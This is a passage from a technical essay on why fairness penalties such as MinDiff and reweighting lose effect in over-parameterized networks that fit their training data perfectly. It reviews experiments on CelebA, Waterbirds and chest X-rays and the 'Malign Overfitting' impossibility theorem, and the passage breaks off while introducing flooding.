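Suppose a network is learning to recognize blond hair, and labels anyone with a score of at least 0.5 as blond. The table shows invented scores for two blond women and two blond men from the training set, and then for four new people. The discrepancies use $\ell = 0.1$.

| Photographs | Blond women's scores | Blond men's scores | Discrepancy | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
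| Training set, early in training | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.30 | 1.17 | 50 points |
| Training set, after a perfect fit | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Test set, after a perfect fit | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.20 | 1.13 | 50 points |

Early in training, the penalty is large and pushes the two groups' scores together. But cross-entropy alone also pushes every blond person's score towards 1, and once it has done so, the groups' training scores are nearly the same and the penalty is close to zero. According to the TensorFlow guide to MinDiff, the penalty shrinks as the two sets of scores become harder to distinguish. The network still misses one of the two new blond men, but they are in the test set, which the penalty never uses.

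The penalty also shrinks faster than the cross-entropy loss. If every blond woman in the training set scores $1-\varepsilon$ and every blond man $1-2\varepsilon$, the discrepancy is about $2\varepsilon^2/\ell^2$, while the cross-entropy is about $\varepsilon$ on each woman's photograph and $2\varepsilon$ on each man's. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the cross-entropy but divides the penalty by four. A larger $\lambda$ only delays the point at which the penalty becomes negligible.

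Veldanda and colleagues observed this in their CelebA networks. At the start, the training FNR gap was small because an untrained network guesses at random for everyone. In the over-parameterized network, the gap then widened before falling to zero at around 20,000 steps, as did the cross-entropy. The remaining 28,000 steps changed little. In the under-parameterized network, the gap stayed above zero throughout, so the penalty continued to act. Veldanda and colleagues call the zero gap in the training data an "illusion of fairness".

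### Why demographic parity is exempt

This argument applies only to criteria that compare error rates, such as equal opportunity. Under demographic parity, a classifier that fits CelebA's training set perfectly still has a gap of about 22 percentage points in the rate of positive predictions, because about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. On Waterbirds, with the two backgrounds as the groups, the gap would be about 84 points.

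A penalty on this gap never disappears by itself, but it works by making the network mislabel people. Equalizing the rates on CelebA with the fewest training errors would require labeling about 15,100 non-blond men as blond. The penalty therefore conflicts with the main loss throughout training, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Large networks can learn to satisfy demographic parity. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that deep networks often do so by identifying each person's race or gender internally and treating the groups differently. The more strongly the researchers enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from the network's internal state. They argue that the network's behavior amounts to disparate treatment and is likely to be unlawful in many situations under US law.

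### MinDiff at different widths

Veldanda and colleagues trained their Waterbirds and CelebA models with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and averaged ten runs for each setting. On Waterbirds, raising $\lambda$ greatly reduced the FNR gap and slightly lowered accuracy in models below the threshold of 400 random features. Above the threshold, it changed neither the gap nor the error.

The CelebA results are less clear. The table gives test error and FNR gap without the penalty and with the penalty at its strongest setting. The threshold on this dataset is at width 11.

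| Width | Error, no penalty | Error, $\lambda = 1.5$ | FNR gap, no penalty | FNR gap, $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.74% | 5.47% | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 7 | 5.07% | 5.48% | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 9 | 5.31% | 5.52% | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | 5.52% | 5.67% | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 19 | 5.36% | 5.45% | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 55 | 4.98% | 5.47% | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| 64 | 4.99% | 5.40% | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The penalty reduces the gap by almost 12 points at width 5, the smallest of these networks, but by only one point at width 64, the largest. One point corresponds to about two of the 180 blond men in the test set and is well within the variation between runs.

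However, most of the contrast comes from width 5. At width 9, still below the threshold, the gap fell by 2.4 points, about the same as at widths 19 and 55. At width 7, the weakest penalty reduced the gap most, by 7 points, compared with 4 for the strongest. The benefit therefore seems to fade as the network approaches the threshold rather than stop abruptly there. Stromberg and colleagues' theory predicts the same gradual decline for reweighting.

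The small networks also had more room to improve. Without a penalty, the FNR gap is larger at width 5 than at width 64, so by this measure extra width alone did no harm. With the strongest penalty, the gaps at all seven widths are between 37 and 43 points, and the width-5 result is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Even where MinDiff works best, the network still misses a much larger share of blond men than of blond women.

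Veldanda and colleagues also claim that, without a penalty, over-parameterized models always have lower error than under-parameterized ones. They repeat the comparison in the abstract of the 2023 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The CelebA table contradicts the claim. Error without a penalty is 4.74% at width 5 and 4.99% at width 64, and the difference is larger than the uncertainty in either number. Error peaks near the threshold and then falls, but it stays above its value at width 5.

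Their preferred measure, fairness-constrained test error, gives even less support to MinDiff. The limit on the FNR gap here is 10 points.

| Width | Fairness-constrained error, no penalty | With MinDiff, $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.92% | 6.36% |
| 19 | 6.51% | 6.54% |
| 64 | 5.76% | 6.07% |

MinDiff did not lower the error at any of these widths, including width 5, where it had reduced the FNR gap most. The increase in error at width 5 is within the uncertainty, but weaker penalties also gave higher errors there than no penalty. Veldanda and colleagues report that an under-parameterized network had the lowest fairness-constrained error of all the widths they tried on CelebA. Among these three widths, though, the widest network without MinDiff had the lowest error.

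One reason may be that this measure already uses separate thresholds for women and men, which reduce the gap that the penalty targets. At width 5, the thresholds cut the gap from 49 points to about 10 and added 1.2 points of error. MinDiff alone left a gap of 37 points and added 0.7 points of error. However, separate thresholds require knowing each person's gender at prediction time, which MinDiff was designed to avoid.

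The results at width 64 also show that the penalty still has some effect. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.5, test error rises steadily from 4.99% to 5.40%, or about 80 more mistakes on the test set. The penalty presumably affects the first 20,000 steps, before the training gap closes, and leads the network to a different perfect fit that is slightly less accurate and hardly fairer.

### Other penalties on faces and chest X-rays

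Veldanda and colleagues tested only MinDiff, but expected other penalties on error rates to fail for the same reason. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues had already tried several such penalties on two very different tasks, but they used only large networks and did not vary width.

One task was to detect five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with one of three penalties. The first penalized the difference between men and women in average loss, the second in true and false positive rates (equalized odds), and the third in how often the model predicts disease (disparate impact, a ratio form of demographic parity). They also tried max-min training, which minimizes the loss of whichever sex currently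 has the higher loss.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition scores higher than one without it. The table gives the gap in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

| Training method | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
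| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Max-min | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that fairness penalties can make a network less fair on new data than no penalty. The test gaps suggest this, but the test set has only 234 X-rays, of which about 105 are of women. The validation set is roughly 190 times as large, and its gaps hardly differ between methods, so much of the variation in the test gaps could be chance. The validation gap was also very small without a penalty, so there was little unfairness for the penalties to remove.

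The disparate impact result is not evidence against the exemption for demographic parity either, because it concerns a gap in AUC, and the demographic parity penalty only equalizes the rate of disease predictions across groups.

Only the equal-loss penalty reduced the average test gap. For consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap fell from 0.088 to 0.016, mostly because the AUC for men dropped from 0.896 to 0.835. The AUC for women rose from 0.808 to 0.819. Differences between age groups also grew. Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, where a model becomes fairer on the attribute in the penalty and less fair on another. They attribute it to the flexible decision boundaries of large networks, but they did not compare these networks with small ones.

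The other task was face recognition on CelebA. The network has to match a new photograph to the right person, and nobody in the test set appears in the training set. The networks recognized women less accurately than men, even though women are 56% of the people in the collection. The penalty was $\alpha$ times the difference in average loss between men and women. The table gives results for a ResNet-18.

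| Training method | Training accuracy, men / women | Test accuracy, men / women | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97.7% / 94.7% | 93.2% / 88.6% | 4.6 |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 79.7% / 80.2% | 93.4% / 89.1% | 4.3 |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 32.8% / 34.1% | 90.9% / 86.9% | 4.0 |
| 30% of men's labels wrong | 73.6% / 89.8% | 92.4% / 89.4% | 3.0 |

(Training accuracy is the share of photographs assigned to the right one of 9,177 people. Test accuracy is the share whose closest match shows the same person, which is easier.)

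This penalty stayed strong enough to lower training accuracy to 80% or less, and it closed the gap between men and women in the training data. But almost none of that equality carried over to new faces. In Veldanda and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the penalty vanished once the network fit its training data perfectly. Preventing a perfect fit would address that problem, but it may not be enough when fairness fails to generalize.

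Giving 30% of the men's photographs the name of another man worked better than the penalty. Women's accuracy rose slightly and men's fell slightly, which reduced the gap from 4.6 to 3.0 points. Doing the same on the X-rays reduced accuracy and had erratic effects on the gap.

Another method required the network to separate women's faces from one another more widely than men's. In a ResNet-152, this cut the accuracy gap between women and men from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set. For people outside the training set, the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points because accuracy for women fell by 5 points.

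One possible remedy is to compute the penalty on data that the network does not otherwise train on. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this in face recognition, setting aside 10% of the training photographs for the penalty. They report that it made test fairness worse in every case, and suggest that the network overfitted the held-out data too. In their results, however, the gap fell from 4.8 to 4.3 points with $\alpha = 0.5$, about the same improvement as with the ordinary penalty, although it rose to 6.0 with $\alpha = 1$.

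### When every group loses accuracy

A penalty can also reduce the gap between groups without helping anyone. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that this is common in large image classifiers. They divide each group's expected error into label noise $N$, bias $B$ (the systematic error of a model that cannot fit the data) and variance $V$ (the extra error from having learned on one particular training set). The expected gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is then

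$$\left| (N_a + B_a + V_a) - (N_b + B_b + V_b) \right|.$$

In a small model, noise and bias make up most of the error. They also appear as training errors, so a penalty on those errors can reduce the gap they cause between groups. A large network fits the training set almost perfectly, and each photograph has only one label, so Zietlow and colleagues treat bias and noise as zero. The gap is then close to $|V_a - V_b|$, the difference in how well the network generalizes to each group, and training errors contain almost no information about it.

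Penalties still often seem to work in large networks, possibly because they make the networks worse in general. Zietlow and colleagues point out that useless classifiers, such as one that guesses at random, also satisfy equal opportunity. Anything that makes a network worse can therefore move it towards equality, and they suggest that penalties may do this by adding noise to training. The width-64 network with MinDiff is consistent with this explanation, since its error rose by 0.4 points while its gap shrank by one point.

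They tested many methods on CelebA, including penalties, oversampling and adversarial training, and averaged the results over 13 labels. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women compared with the same network without it. The group with higher accuracy lost more, so the gap shrank. When they varied the strength of a penalty on the equal opportunity gap, accuracy in the worse-off group fell as the gap narrowed. The groups in this comparison are all men and all women, so the accuracy figures could hide gains for blond men.

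*Levelling down* can happen even when training works properly. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* explains that it is often the most accurate way to meet an equality constraint. When a developer cannot improve results for the worse-off group, the remaining option is to lower them for the other group. Levelling down does not occur if the model is too limited to treat the groups differently, but a large network that can recognize gender from a face can treat them differently.

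Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst group's error instead of the gap between groups, and improving generalization in that worst group. Their method, g-SMOTE, generates new training faces by blending a photograph with similar ones that have the same label. An adaptive version checks each group's performance on held-out data during training and generates more faces for whichever group is doing worst.

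| Groups and training set | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 10,000 photographs | Baseline | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 |
| Gender and label, 160,000 photographs | Baseline | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 |
| | g-SMOTE | 87.3% | 61.8% | 21.9 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 |

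With two groups, the method improved accuracy slightly but widened the equal opportunity gap, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected it. With the four groups that combine gender and label, the adaptive version raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Synthetic faces alone made almost no difference with four groups. Most of the improvement came from using held-out data to decide which group needed more examples, and average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

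### Tests with other data and criteria

Some large networks have learned to satisfy a fairness penalty without overfitting it. *Equal Improvability* (2022) cites Cherepanova and colleagues' results and tests three penalties on German credit records, using a five-layer network large enough to be over-parameterized for that dataset. All three performed well on training and test data. But they were designed to promote equal improvability, which requires that rejected applicants in each group be equally likely to qualify after a limited amount of effort. This criterion depends on the model's decisions and not on the true labels, so a model that fits the labels perfectly can still violate it. As with demographic parity, the penalty can therefore still affect training. The result counts against the claim that penalties always fail in large networks, but it does not contradict the argument about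 error rates.

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), every method tested on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, was fairer on the training data than on new data, and the difference was largest when there were few training examples. This agrees with the face recognition results, although the COMPAS data is much simpler.

The 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues suggests that poor tuning may also distort comparisons between fairness methods. Once they had tuned ordinary training carefully and taken accuracy into account, most of the fairness methods they tested did not clearly outperform it. The optimizer, learning rate and pretrained weights all affected fairness, and using the same settings for every method could make the comparison unfair. Veldanda and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for all their baseline CelebA networks, which may have suited some widths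 better than others. Tan and colleagues also found that data augmentation often improved fairness and accuracy together, as we would expect from Zietlow and colleagues' argument about generalization.

Changing the target of the penalty may also help. *Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, finds that the usual equality constraint fails in over-parameterized models. The proposed correction is to overcompensate by slightly favoring the disadvantaged group during training. This probably works because a perfect fit no longer meets the constraint automatically. The right amount of overcompensation depends on the data. The paper provides a range to search, and the sign of the right amount is that each group contributes equally, on average, to the model's predictions.

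## Whether a model that fits its training data perfectly can be fair

Reweighting and MinDiff lose most of their effect in networks that fit their training data perfectly, but a better method might still make such a network fair. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in one family of linear problems, no method using only the training data can find a classifier that is fair and fits that data perfectly, although a fair classifier that makes some training errors can be learned. The result requires a strong spurious feature and restricts how that feature's correlation with the label differs between groups. Other researchers have proved that a perfect fit can be fair outside those conditions.

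### Two environments with different correlations

The data come from two environments, which could be two hospitals or, in a fairness problem, women and men. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common in both. An example with label $y$ from environment $e$ has $d$ input numbers, with the distribution

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(y\,(\mu_c + \theta_e\,\mu_s),\ \sigma^2 I_d\big).$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the core feature, which relates to the label in the same way in every environment. The spurious feature $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to $\mu_c$, and $\theta_e$ sets its correlation with the label in environment $e$. When $\theta_e = 1$, the spurious feature is evidence for the right label. When $\theta_e = 0$, it contains no information about the label, and when $\theta_e = -1$, it is evidence for the wrong one. The lengths of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are $r_c$ and $r_s$. The training set has $N$ examples,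 $N_1$ from the first environment and $N_2$ from the second.

A linear classifier $w$ predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its error rate in an environment with correlation $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{err}_\theta(w) = \Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\, w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

The robust error is the highest value of this rate over all $\theta$ from $-1$ to 1, including environments outside the training data. It is at least one half whenever $|w\cdot\mu_s|$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, because a fully reversed spurious feature then cancels or outweighs the core feature. The same formula gives the false negative rate (FNR) in each environment. The FNR gap between the two environments is therefore zero, as equal opportunity requires, only if $w\cdot\mu_s = 0$, which means the classifier ignores the spurious feature.

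Wald and colleagues ask for slightly more than zero training error. A classifier separates the data with normalized margin $\gamma$ if every training example satisfies

$$\frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\|w\|} > \gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

The length of an input is roughly $\sigma\sqrt d$, so dividing by it keeps $\gamma$ comparable as the number of inputs grows.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 sets $\theta_1 = 1$ and allows any margin $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$, which is 1/120 for 900 examples. It also requires $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288 N_2}$, so the spurious feature cannot be more than slightly reversed in the second environment. For any such problem there are values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d > N$ for which the following all hold with high probability:

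1. A fair classifier is learnable. A two-stage method keeps the robust error below any target chosen in advance.
2. A perfect fit is reachable. The plain average of the vectors $y_i x_i$ classifies every training example correctly, with a normalized margin of $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. A learned perfect fit is not fair. If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random and the learner has only the training data, any classifier it learns that separates the data with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

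The max-margin theorem of Sagawa and colleagues applies only to the classifier that long training converges to. The third part here applies to every learning rule, so changing the penalty, the weights or the optimizer cannot help if the resulting classifier still separates the data with that margin.

### Why a perfect fit relies on the spurious feature

Any learned classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them:

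$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i + u.$$

The remainder $u$ has no effect on the training predictions. The data are the learner's only source of information about $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$, so when $d$ is large, $u$ is almost certainly also nearly perpendicular to both. It therefore hardly changes how much the classifier relies on either feature, and the classifier effectively lies in the span of the data.

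The next step is to work out what the margin requires of the weights $\beta_i$. In high dimensions the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular, and with the theorem's choice of $r_c$ and $r_s$ it is much larger than either feature. The output on a training example then comes almost entirely from its own noise, so $y_i(w\cdot x_i) \approx \beta_i \sigma^2 d$. The length of $w$ is at least about $\sigma\sqrt d\,\|\beta\|$. Substituting both into the definition of the margin gives

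$$\beta_i > \gamma\,\|\beta\| \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A perfect fit with this margin needs a positive weight on every example, including all those from the environment with the strong spurious correlation.

Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the total weights of the two environments. Adding up the contributions of the features gives

$$w\cdot\mu_c \approx r_c^2\,(B_1 + B_2), \qquad w\cdot\mu_s \approx r_s^2\,(\theta_1 B_1 + \theta_2 B_2).$$

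When $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 \geq 0$, no negative weight cancels the spurious feature. If $r_s$ is large enough relative to $r_c$, the classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, and its robust error is at least one half.

The table applies these formulas to 800 and 100 examples, with $\theta_2 = 0$ and a spurious feature twice as long as the core one. The last column is $w\cdot\mu_s$ divided by $w\cdot\mu_c$. If this value is 1 or more, the robust error is at least one half.

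| Weights on the examples | Normalized margin | Spurious reliance relative to core |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every example | 0.033 | 3.6 |
| Same total for each environment | 0.012 | 2.0 |
| As uneven as a margin of 1/120 allows | 0.008 | 1.6 |
| Zero for the first environment | About 0 | 0 |

Moving weight to the smaller environment makes the classifier fairer but shrinks the margin, and at complete fairness the 800 examples from the first environment have no weight. With a smaller margin, the classifier could rely even less on the spurious feature. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small margins only because $r_s$ and $r_c$ are chosen after $\gamma$ is fixed, and a smaller margin requires a stronger spurious feature.

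### A fair perfect fit that exists but cannot be learned

Wald and colleagues point out that classifiers with zero training error and low robust error do exist in these problems. Anyone who knew $\mu_s$ could construct one by taking a perfect fit and removing its component along the spurious feature:

$$w' = w - \frac{w\cdot\mu_s}{r_s^2}\,\mu_s.$$

The new classifier does not use the spurious feature. Its outputs on the training examples come almost entirely from noise, so they hardly change, and it still classifies every training example correctly.

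A learner has to estimate $\mu_s$ from the data. The obvious estimate is the average of $y_i x_i$ in the first environment minus the average in the second, which equals $(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\mu_s$ plus noise. With 800 and 100 examples in the two environments, the squared length of this noise is about $0.011\,\sigma^2 d$. The theorem's problems have weak features, whose squared length is well below $\sigma^2 d/N$, or $0.0011\,\sigma^2 d$, so the squared length of the noise is at least ten times that of the spurious feature.

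The classifier uses this same noise to memorize its training examples. If $\theta_2 = 0$, subtracting enough of the estimate to cancel the spurious feature removes all the weight from the first environment, leaving only the average over the second. The classifier becomes fair but no longer fits the first environment's data. By the third part of the theorem, a better estimate from the same data would not avoid the problem.

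The theorem assumes that the learner has no information beyond the training data. A developer might learn about a spurious feature from other sources, such as photographs of landscapes without birds, and the theorem does not apply to that case.

### Fitting each environment separately

The two-stage method gives up the perfect fit. It first splits each environment's examples in half. In the first stage, it uses one half to compute a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each the average of $y_i x_i$. In the second stage, it uses the other half to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, for the combination

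$$w = v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2.$$

It chooses them to classify the held-out examples as well as possible while satisfying equal opportunity between the environments.

Suppose $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 1/2$. Apart from noise, $w_1$ is $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2$ is $\mu_c + \mu_s/2$. Subtracting half of $w_1$ from $w_2$ leaves $\mu_c/2$, so the spurious feature cancels and some of the core feature remains. But the subtraction gives negative weights to the examples used to form $w_1$, so the classifier will get many of them wrong.

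The constraint works in high dimensions because the second stage has only two free parameters, too few to memorize the held-out examples, so the gap measured on those examples is reliable. Cherepanova and colleagues also computed a fairness penalty on held-out faces, but they were adjusting a whole network, and they suspected that it overfit those faces too.

### Simulations and Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues simulated the model with 800 and 100 examples, $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$, $r_c = 1$ and $r_s = 2$. They compared the two-stage method with ordinary training and five methods (MMD, CORAL, VREx, IRM and group DRO) meant to produce the same behavior in every environment. MMD and CORAL match the distribution of the network's features across environments, VREx penalizes differences in loss, and IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

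With few inputs, the five methods had lower robust error than ordinary training. As the number of inputs grew, they all eventually fit the training data perfectly, and their robust error converged on that of ordinary training. The two-stage method remained robust and did not reach a perfect fit. Its advantage probably extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, because the proof requires the ratio of $r_s^2$ to $r_c^2$ to be at least 32, and it was only 4 in the simulation.

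The Waterbirds test, like the earlier experiments on that dataset, used random features from a frozen ResNet-18, and it treated the two backgrounds as the environments. Adding the MinDiff penalty to a single classifier reduced the gap in false negative rate (FNR) in small models. It had no effect in models with about 1,000 or more features, which fit their training data perfectly. Veldanda and colleagues had found the same failure.

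The two-stage version fitted a separate classifier to each background and applied MinDiff only to the two numbers that combine the classifiers. The penalty reduced the FNR gap by about 20% on average compared with the same two-stage classifier without it, so a gap of 30 points, for example, would fall to 24. The reduction did not depend on width, but most of the unfairness remained.

The test also departs from the method in the theorem. Both stages used the whole training set, which has only 56 waterbirds on land, because splitting it would have left very few examples for measuring the gap. This choice is understandable, but it means the second stage lacks the fresh data that make it reliable in theory.

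### How much the theorem rules out

The condition on $\theta_2$ excludes cases that matter in practice. With 800 and 100 examples in the two environments and a margin of 1/120, $\theta_2$ must exceed about $-0.04$. A spurious feature that is partly reversed in the second environment, with $\theta_2 = -1/2$, violates this condition. But giving that environment twice the total weight of the first cancels the spurious feature while every example keeps a positive weight. In high dimensions, the resulting classifier is fair and fits the data perfectly, with a normalized margin of about 0.006.

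Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, had already proved a positive result for a full reversal. They divide the data by whether the attribute agrees with the label, so that $\theta$ is 1 in the majority and $-1$ in the minority. They use the loss that Kini and colleagues proposed, with each group's margin roughly inversely proportional to its size. The linear model it produces fits every training example, and they bound its worst-group error by

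$$Q\!\left(\frac{c\,(r_c^2 + r_s^2)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution, $c$ is a constant and the noise has variance 1. The bound goes to zero if the combined strength of the features grows faster than $\sqrt d$. It holds for any imbalance between the groups, provided that the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one.

A developer who knows the background of every Waterbirds training image can divide the dataset in the same way. The impossibility theorem therefore does not rule out a fair model that fits the Waterbirds training data perfectly. However, the best network that Kini and colleagues trained on Waterbirds still misclassified about a fifth of the images in the group where it was least accurate.

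A high robust error also does not necessarily mean a large gap between the environments in the training data. Suppose a classifier relies equally on the two features, and the core feature alone would put examples two standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. Its false negative rate is 0.003% at $\theta = 1$, 2.3% at $\theta = 0$ and 50% at $\theta = -1$. If the training environments are $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, their false negative rates differ by only 2.3 points, and the 50% error occurs in an environment absent from the training data. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence about robustness to a changed correlation than about the size of the gap that a fairness audit would measure.

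Another difference is that labels are balanced in the theorem. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those on land. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that if a network's internal features have the same overall distribution in two groups, but the label is more common in one of them, no informative classifier built on those features can satisfy equalized odds. MMD and CORAL make the groups' feature distributions more similar, so on data like Waterbirds they could conflict with equal error rates even in a small model.

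*Malign Overfitting* proves that interpolation and invariance conflict in some linear problems with suitably chosen feature strengths. The proof does not cover networks that learn their own features. The paper's 2022 subtitle, "Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance", therefore describes the result better than the one listed on the ICLR conference website, "Interpolation and Invariance are Fundamentally at Odds".

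### Later work on fair perfect fits

Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, worked out what a fair perfect fit costs the majority. They use the same two groups as Behnia and colleagues, and let the developer require a larger margin on minority examples. When the core and spurious features are equally strong, with combined strength $R = r_c^2 + r_s^2$, the error in group $b$ is roughly

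$$\exp\!\left(-\,C\,\alpha_b n_b\,\frac{R^2}{d}\right),$$

where $n_b$ is the group's size, $\alpha_b$ is its share of the squared training targets and $C$ is a constant. A larger $\alpha_b n_b$ means a lower error. The table gives its value for 190 majority and 10 minority examples, the sizes in one of their simulations.

| Required margins | $\alpha_b n_b$, minority | $\alpha_b n_b$, majority |
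|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 180.5 |
| Inversely proportional to group size | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The adjustment equalizes the groups by improving the minority's exponent 19-fold and reducing the majority's by the same factor. Increasing the minority margins further would make the majority the worst-performing group, as the simulation confirmed. Lai and Muthukumar also found that a ridge penalty, which stops the model from fitting perfectly, changes only the constants in these bounds, so giving up the perfect fit does not remove the tradeoff in this setting.

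Another approach is to change which of the perfectly fitting models training selects. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. The inputs included a core feature that determines the label exactly, noise, and a spurious feature ten times as large as the core feature. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in the training data. The model reached 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

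This model had fewer parameters than examples, so the harm does not require a high parameter count. But the model fit its training data perfectly, so it was over-parameterized in the sense of being past the interpolation threshold.

Puli and colleagues also prove that a model can learn a fair perfect fit to the same data. If a classifier has fewer input features than training examples and the same margin on every example, it must use only the core feature. The equal margins impose more equations than there are weights, and only a solution that relies on the core feature alone satisfies them all. They therefore designed losses that rise again once an example's margin passes a set level. These losses reduced reliance on spurious features in several image and language tasks, without labels for those features in the training data.

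The proof does not extend to wider linear models. When there are more input dimensions than training examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some rely on the spurious feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise finds that networks trained with a squared loss can rely on such features, and that penalizing the size of the outputs does not change their decision boundary.

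Extra width can help with a different kind of robustness, which is robustness to small changes in an input, such as slightly altered pixels. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Price of Robustness* that if labels are noisy, a classifier that fits $n$ examples perfectly with only about $n$ parameters must have a decision boundary close to typical inputs. Keeping the boundary further away requires on the order of $nd$ parameters. Their result does not bound the error when a spurious correlation changes.

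A model with many more parameters than it needs can also reach a fair solution if its training prevents a perfect fit. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) proves this for a regression problem in which the outcome depends on a core part that is the same in every environment and a spurious part that varies. When each training step uses data from only one environment and the steps are large, the spurious part changes too much from step to step for the model to learn it. If each step mixes data from different environments, the model also learns the average spurious part. The proof requires the spurious part to vary substantially relative to its average. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the outcomes in the training data include the spurious part, so a model that ignores it cannot fit them perfectly.

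## Stopping a wide network before it fits the training data perfectly

A developer can keep a wide network from fitting its training data perfectly. Reweighting, group DRO and MinDiff all work through the training loss, and they lose much of their effect as that loss approaches zero. On one view, zero loss is the problem and width only makes it easier to reach. If so, a wide network whose loss stays above zero should respond to these methods much as a small one does. MinDiff experiments on CelebA support this view, but reweighting experiments on the same dataset support it only partly.

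### Regularization needs a group objective

Regularization is any change to training that makes a network fit its training data less closely. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues tried two strong forms of it. The first was to raise the penalty on the squared size of the parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds. The second was to stop training after a small number of epochs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

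| Regularization | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization lowered accuracy on the worst group under ordinary training and raised it much higher under group DRO. A network that cannot fit every training example will misclassify some of them, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy even on the training set was only 35.7% under ordinary training, compared with 97.5% under group DRO.

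The gains came with lower average accuracy. On CelebA, group DRO's average fell from 94.7% to 93.5% with the strong penalty and to 91.8% with early stopping. Regularized networks also did not generalize equally well to all groups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest.

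### How each method keeps the loss above zero

Weight decay adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, so the parameters cannot grow indefinitely once the network makes no training errors. In a toy model with one parameter $c$ and a loss of $e^{-c}$, training ends where $e^{-c} = 2\lambda c$. The remaining loss is about 0.27 if $\lambda = 0.1$ but about 0.001 if $\lambda = 0.0001$, so a standard penalty can leave the loss very close to zero.

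Early stopping ends training once the loss on validation data has risen for a set number of steps. With small batches, the loss at each step is estimated from fewer examples, which makes the estimate noisier. The training loss therefore falls more slowly, but it can still eventually reach zero.

Flooding sets the level of the loss directly. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed replacing the loss $L$ with

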